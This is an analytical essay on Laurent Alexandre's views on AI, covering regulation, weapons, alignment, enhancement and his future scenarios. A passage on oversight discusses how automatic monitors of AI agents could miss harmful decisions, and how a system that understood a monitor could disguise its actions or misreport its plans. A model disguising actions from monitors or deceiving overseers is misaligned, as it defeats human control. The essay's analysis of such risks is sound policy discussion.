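Alexandre wants more state control of online speech. His 2023 book, quoted by Agence Europe, accuses Western governments and the European Commission of shirking their responsibilities by asking platforms to police themselves. He compares this to appointing Mark Zuckerberg and Google's bosses "editors-in-chief of the world". The White House accord is open to much the same complaint because it relies on companies' voluntary commitments.

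He rejects a ban on killer robots. In the same book he calls the slogan against them "suicide" and says that disarming in the age of AI would guarantee colonisation. He also warns of a "Munich of military AI", a reference to the 1938 agreement in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler. He argues that by 2040 nobody will agree to send their children to certain death against such machines, so a country without its own could not fight.

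Most of his views are consistent with each other. A person can want looser rules on collecting data and still object to companies deciding what is true, and his views on weapons follow from his views on the race. His view of international law is the exception, because if states will take any risk to get ahead, they seem unlikely to sign the agreements he expects or keep to them.

### Alignment and his two limits

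Alignment researchers train models to behave well, test them for deception, and study their internal workings to learn why they act as they do. Alexandre discusses none of this in the 2017 interview, the June 2023 talk, the Revue interview or the interview of November 2026. In 2017 he proposed a political safeguard, telling Miailhe that humanity's "life insurance" against hostile AI was its cohesion around common values and a refusal to entrust everything to silicon brains.

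His doubt that alignment will last has support among specialists. Newport's *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people* quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). But Christiano responded by joining a safety team at OpenAI's non-profit. Alexandre leaves out the option of working on safety, which is odd for an entrepreneur who expects technology to solve most other problems.

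In November 2026 he did propose restraints. He said people should not let AI improve itself without control or make decisions without their authorisation, and he refused to give it political power. That refusal is no longer unusual. Even Meta's head of AI has warned against handing society over to machines, according to Euronews' *Le patron de l'IA de Meta alerte contre une société livrée aux machines* (2026).

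Much depends on what "control" over self-improvement means, because AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, which is a weak form of self-improvement. Coxon accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. To enforce the limit, a regulator would have to decide which steps need human approval, for example every large training run that uses methods an AI designed. Inspectors would need to see what each laboratory's computers were doing, in China as well as in California. This would be a moratorium on one kind of research. It would need the same verification as a general pause and, if Alexandre is right about the race, should fail for the same reason. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes a June 2026 proposal for a mechanism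 that could monitor and enforce an optional pause in response to this danger, and dismisses it as a throwaway response. An optional scheme would be weakest against the countries and companies most tempted to stay out.

Human authorisation is hard to scale. If a company had 1,000 AI agents each making one important decision a minute, and a person needed 30 seconds to check each decision, 500 people would have to be checking at any moment. Employing them would cancel much of the saving from using AI. Companies will more likely approve whole categories of action in advance and use automatic monitors to flag anything suspicious.

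Such monitors would have to be very accurate. The 1,000 agents in this example make 1.44 million decisions a day. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. On an average day, it would still miss more than one harmful decision, and people would have to check about 14,400 false alarms, which is 120 hours of work. It would do worse against a system that understood how the monitor worked and disguised its actions. Human approval also means little unless people understand what they are approving, and an AI's own account of its plans is weak evidence when its honesty is in doubt.

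Alexandre's second limit, that AI may take no decision without authorisation, also brings him close to people he has attacked. The AI Act, which he calls a "gift" to American companies, already requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that humans can oversee them. Many campaigners against killer robots want a similar rule for war, requiring a person to control each decision to kill. Alexandre's limit would make it hard to allow a weapon that picks its own targets. He could answer that an officer authorises the mission and the machine only carries it out. That might be acceptable for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, where a human would be too slow, but a swarm of drones sent to hunt soldiers for a week would make nearly all the decisions that matter.

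## How does his optimism fit with his warnings?

Alexandre expects great benefits from the technology he fears. In *We'll be thankful for all the progress in healthcare*, an interview with Technologist after his 2017 book, he said that finding a good doctor often depends on knowledge and contacts, and that AI could give everybody the same high standard of care. In his 2023 essay for the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he looked forward to the conquest of space, the retreat of death and the transmission of thoughts. His book of that year includes sections titled, in translation, "Growth is more indispensable than ever" and "Solving the ecological crisis using AI".

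Alexandre reconciles his optimism with his warnings by treating greater capability as the answer to danger. He believes that nobody can hold the machines back, and that people therefore have to become more capable along with them.

Some of his optimism has faded. In 2017 he told Miailhe that fear of mass unemployment was irrational in the short term. As proof, he said that in 1930 the mayor of Palo Alto, which later became the centre of Silicon Valley, had begged President Hoover to regulate job-destroying technology. By early 2024 he expected AI to marginalise a large part of the population.

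His hopes for long life were always weakly supported. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that living to 200 would soon be common, because a person who ages by a year comes only nine months closer to death. He expected to gain several decades by 2050, but a gain of three months a year adds up to less than nine years over 35 years.

### Why he fears AI more than climate change

Alexandre accepts that global warming is a problem. In an interview with Canlorbe, *An encounter with Laurent Alexandre*, he said that controlling carbon emissions would be "incredibly complicated" and take several very difficult decades. But he objects to predictions of collapse. In his 2023 essay, he compares them to the terrors of Christians around the year 1000 and tells schools to stop speaking for "apocalyptic ayatollahs".

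The essay gives one reason, which is that children cannot compete with AI if school convinces them that the world is ending. This reason is about what the belief does to children, not whether it is true, and it would be an equally good reason not to tell them that a machine may exterminate them.

The book's section titles suggest two more reasons: every predicted end of the world has failed to happen, and brains adapted to hunting mammoths are bad at resisting apocalyptic preachers. Both reasons also apply to warnings about AI. The first is weak anyway, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

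Alexandre could have made a better argument in the essay by distinguishing climate change from superintelligence. Mainstream climate science forecasts severe and growing harm, but not human extinction. And unlike the atmosphere, a superintelligence might change its plans to defeat people who are trying to control it.

He also fears what would happen without growth. One section title warns that forecasts of collapse could be self-fulfilling, and that without growth "1793", the year the Terror began, is just around the corner. That may be true, but his own forecast that nobody can slow AI down could also be self-fulfilling.

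His hopes for the environment depend on AI continuing to do what people ask. According to another section title, managing sea levels will be easy in the age of AI. He could reply that weak AI would be enough to design better batteries and sea defences. But if the job needs superintelligence, his hopes depend on people keeping control of it, and he doubts they will.

### Education first, then the brain

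Alexandre's plan starts with schooling that makes children complementary to AI. He told Technologist that schools should use neuroscience and even DNA analysis to fit teaching to each pupil. In a 2019 article for The Progressive Post, he asked politicians to fund research on teaching methods as heavily as the fight against cancer.

He does not think this will be enough. In his 2023 essay, he cites a French reform that halved class sizes for six-year-olds in the poorest districts. The share of pupils in great difficulty fell from 40 to 37 per cent in French and from 40 to 34 per cent in mathematics, which he calls a very weak effect for an enormous cost. He therefore expects education to become "a branch of medicine" from 2040, and neuro-enhancement to replace taxation as the way to reduce inequality. He calls a universal income a nightmare that would park people from school until the nursing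 home.

Neuro-enhancement could mean brain implants, like those of Musk's Neuralink, or the selection and genetic modification of embryos. Alexandre told Technologist that he found neither attractive, although he expected both. If he had to choose, he would prefer embryo selection to implants, just as he would prefer cardiac stem cells to an artificial heart. He called himself "bio-progressive rather than post-humanist". Jehin, in his review for Agence Europe, thought Alexandre still leaned towards selection, "at least for the moment".

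Embryo selection may achieve no more than the school reform he dismisses. The smaller classes raised mathematics results by 0.13 standard deviations, which would be about 2 points on an IQ scale. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score would add about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. The comparison is rough, because a mathematics test is not an IQ test and gains at school may fade. Genetic predictors have improved since, but nobody has shown that selection can add tens of points.

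Alexandre concedes that both methods raise ethical problems, and writes in the 2023 book that "life, awareness, humans will be infinitely manipulable". But he doesn't expect ethical objections to stop anyone. In his early 2024 interview with the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he said that we change our ethics the way we change shirts, and pointed out that North American doctors once lobotomised adolescents for masturbating. The example works better as a warning against his plan, because the doctors approved of a brain operation and were badly wrong.

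He also said access would be no problem, because implants would get cheaper as mobile phones did. Falling chip prices do not lower the price of a neurosurgeon's time or a cycle of IVF. He appears more cautious in the 2023 book, where he predicts in a section title that the march towards equal intelligence will begin with an explosion of inequality.

These views put him close to transhumanism, whether or not he calls himself a transhumanist. Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018) reports a debate that year in which Testart, a biologist who helped produce France's first IVF baby, called the movement's ideas infantile and said that eugenics was another word for transhumanism. Alexandre did not deny the link, and replied that IVF could serve either medicine or augmentation. Even when he has distanced himself from transhumanists, he has expected them to win and been willing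 to use some of their methods.

### The three scenarios

In the 2023 book Alexandre describes three possible futures, which Jehin summarises.

The first is a "great conservative leap backwards". Alexandre expects that as AI destroys more jobs, more people will vote for parties that promise to put everything back as it was, until one is elected. He also expects many people to resist implants and embryo selection. He calls them the "Amish of intelligence" and thinks they will end up on the margins. In the 2017 version, as Picard describes it, humanity splits into a group with extremely high IQs and a group that seems mentally deficient by comparison. The state creates a minimum benefit for the second group's "cognitive inferiority", and the political divide is between bioconservatives and transhumanists instead of left and right.

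In the second scenario, a race for intelligence follows the arms race. Countries and rival groups, still divided by religion and ethnicity, enhance their populations because they consider this essential for dominating others. Jehin notes that this could make conflicts worse.

The third is a slide into neuro-dictatorship. Technology giants, autocrats or single parties could run it, and Alexandre sees China's social control as a mild early version. Eventually a self-aware strong AI could take over and decide whether to enslave or destroy humans.

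Jehin finds none of the three cheerful and points out that they could happen together. Alexandre hopes for a different future, a "society of general increased intelligence" that he describes as "ultra-egalitarian".

His own plan could easily produce the second scenario. In the 2023 essay, he asks what will become of European babies if the Chinese and Americans turn out gifted children on an assembly line, which is an argument for joining the race. If China and Europe both raised their average IQ by 15 points, neither would gain an advantage over the other, although both might get better doctors and engineers. Both would still be under pressure to go further, since whoever went to 20 points would be ahead again.

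### Can people keep up?

By Alexandre's own figures, embryo selection cannot keep human intelligence level with AI. In the 2023 essay he credits GPT-4 with a verbal IQ of 155 and says that ChatGPT gains 3 points a month. Such scores may mean little for a machine, but at that rate AI would gain more in a month than embryo selection is estimated to add, and 900 points in a 25-year generation.

Timing is a bigger problem for his plan than the scores. A child whose parents select an embryo in 2027 will turn 20 around 2048, yet Alexandre expects superintelligence during the next French presidential term. In the essay, he wants schools in 2050 to make every child as intelligent as ChatGPT. If he means the ChatGPT of 2023, pupils would reach its level 27 years after it did. The plan was more plausible when he told Technologist that strong AI was some decades away.

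Implants could work faster, because adults could have them and the connected AI would keep improving. But the human would still slow the pair down. Suppose a project needs one hour of human judgement and nine hours of work that a machine can do. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, the project takes about 65 minutes, and an implant that doubles the speed of the human part cuts this to about 35. A machine that could also supply the judgement would finish in six minutes, which would give companies a strong reason to leave the human out.

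Alexandre answers that humans evolved alongside nature and then alongside their tools, and must now coevolve with AI. The objection to coevolution is in his next sentence, where he notes that the neuron has had 550 million years to evolve and GPT-4 a few months.

However, people can work well with AI without matching it, and the 2023 book has a section on the "complementarity of intelligences". Another section title calls "anti-silicon racism" suicidal. In the November 2026 interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he discussed preparing young people to collaborate with AI and limiting what it may do. He did not mention implants or embryo selection. If he has moved away from them, his plan is easier to defend, but it then depends on AI staying within those limits.

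Enhancement could still be worthwhile if its purpose is to narrow the gaps between people, since that does not require anyone to outthink a machine. It might also help reduce the danger from AI. Yudkowsky, who fears superintelligence, wants more intelligent humans because they might work out how to align AI. But he wants to stop AI development first, because raising and training such people takes time. Alexandre also accepts enhancement, but he rejects the delay that would give it time to work.

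### Would an implant protect its user?

Alexandre told Miailhe that, in Musk's view, the human brain can survive only if it is combined with an implant. He said the implants would pass through blood vessels in the neck, so surgeons would not need to open the skull. Synchron, a competitor of Musk's company Neuralink, developed that method. Neuralink places threads in the brain through an opening in the skull, and its first patients were paralysed people who used the implant to control a computer.

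An implant that only reads brain signals can reveal what its user intends, and one that also stimulates the brain could change what the user feels or wants. Raising intelligence would require far more contact with the brain than moving a cursor does, so a more useful implant would give more access to whoever controlled its software. Users would also depend on the maker staying in business. Around 2020, the American company Second Sight ran out of money and left hundreds of blind people with retinal implants it no longer supported.

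A brain-computer interface is an odd defence against a hostile superintelligence, because it does not change the AI's goals and gives it a route into the brain, which machines could not previously reach. Picard quotes Alexandre himself warning that our freedom of thought, memories and convictions will all be "within reach of manipulation". In the 2017 interview, Alexandre also said that these interfaces would radically accelerate the AI "tsunami", so they could make the problem worse while people waited for them to help.

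In the 2023 book, he proposes new professions as protection: neuro-ethics experts, regulators of brain prostheses, and journalists who would guard against "neuro-manipulators". France's Agence de la biomédecine wants a robust legal framework for implants, because they could be exploited for commercial or political ends and could pressure people to meet a standard of mental performance. Alexandre's proposal therefore depends on strong regulators, although he has spent years attacking Europe for regulating too much.

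He also wants some things left alone. In a chapter title in the 2023 book, he proposes "body, mind and chance" as three pillars to replace liberty, equality and fraternity. In that chapter he calls for preserving reality and "our body of flesh", says that connection to the "matrix" must remain optional, and recommends relying on chance rather than taking the risk of choosing.

These conditions are hard to reconcile with the plan. He prefers embryo selection, which replaces chance with choice. Connection would remain legally optional, but he predicts that parents will see neuro-enhancement as their only hope of giving their children a future. Parents who believe that will not feel free to refuse.

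### What his critics get right

Nicolas Neysen, in *Les hallucinations d'un transhumaniste* (2023), makes the most specific complaints. Neysen, who teaches digital strategy in Liège, heard Alexandre speak at a company conference in Wavre, Belgium, and compared the talk to stand-up comedy. He objected to three claims.

Alexandre said that AI is more empathetic than humans because hunger makes doctors less attentive to patients but doesn't affect AI. Researchers at the University of California had found that evaluators rated a chatbot's answers to patients as more empathetic than doctors' answers. But the chatbot's answers were 168 to 245 words long and the doctors' were 17 to 62, and Neysen points out that a longer answer suggests more time and care. The study also left out the eye contact and body language of a real consultation. Alexandre overstated the result, but his argument about risk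 doesn't depend on it, because a machine can win people's trust through text alone, whether or not it is kinder than a doctor in person.

Neysen's second complaint matters more for AI risk. Alexandre predicted that IT departments would absorb human resources, because AI would make strategic decisions and supervise their execution, leaving human managers obsolete. Neysen called it nonsense to equate AI with the biological brain, and expected companies to need human management more than ever. If Neysen is right, people will keep more control than Alexandre fears. The mathematical results of 2026 have made the comparison with human brains harder to dismiss, at least for reasoning, but they do not show whether a company can run without managers.

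The third claim was that AI will make the world greener because it uses less energy for a given task. Neysen replied that training GPT-3 took about 10 gigawatt-hours, and that answering users' requests took another gigawatt-hour a day. By those figures, ten days of use consumed as much energy as the training. If AI cut the energy for a task to a tenth but people ran twenty times as many tasks, total consumption would double. This is a good objection to Alexandre's ecological optimism, but it is irrelevant to whether AI might escape control.

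Alexandre cites witch hunts, Aztec sacrifices and crime since the Middle Ages to argue that the world "has never been such a safe place". Jehin accuses him of using data selectively and answers that the genocides of the twentieth century alone killed far more people than the Aztecs sacrificed. Even if the world is safer than it was, a long decline in violence is weak evidence about the risks of a technology with no precedent, and Alexandre assumes the same in his own warnings.

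Picard, a gentler critic, says that Alexandre admits the weaknesses of IQ but still builds much of his argument on it, and that readers should not take all his claims about genetics literally. These criticisms weaken Alexandre's remedy more than his warning, because the danger from a capable machine does not depend on IQ tests. Even if DNA explains half of the differences in intelligence, clinics can select only for variants whose effects they know, which account for a much smaller share.

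Progress in AI has supported Alexandre's general claim that machines would soon rival experts at intellectual work, but not his prediction of how society would react. He wrote in 2023 that a social crisis would begin as soon as ChatGPT-5 spread. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and no revolt on the scale of the Yellow Vests followed.
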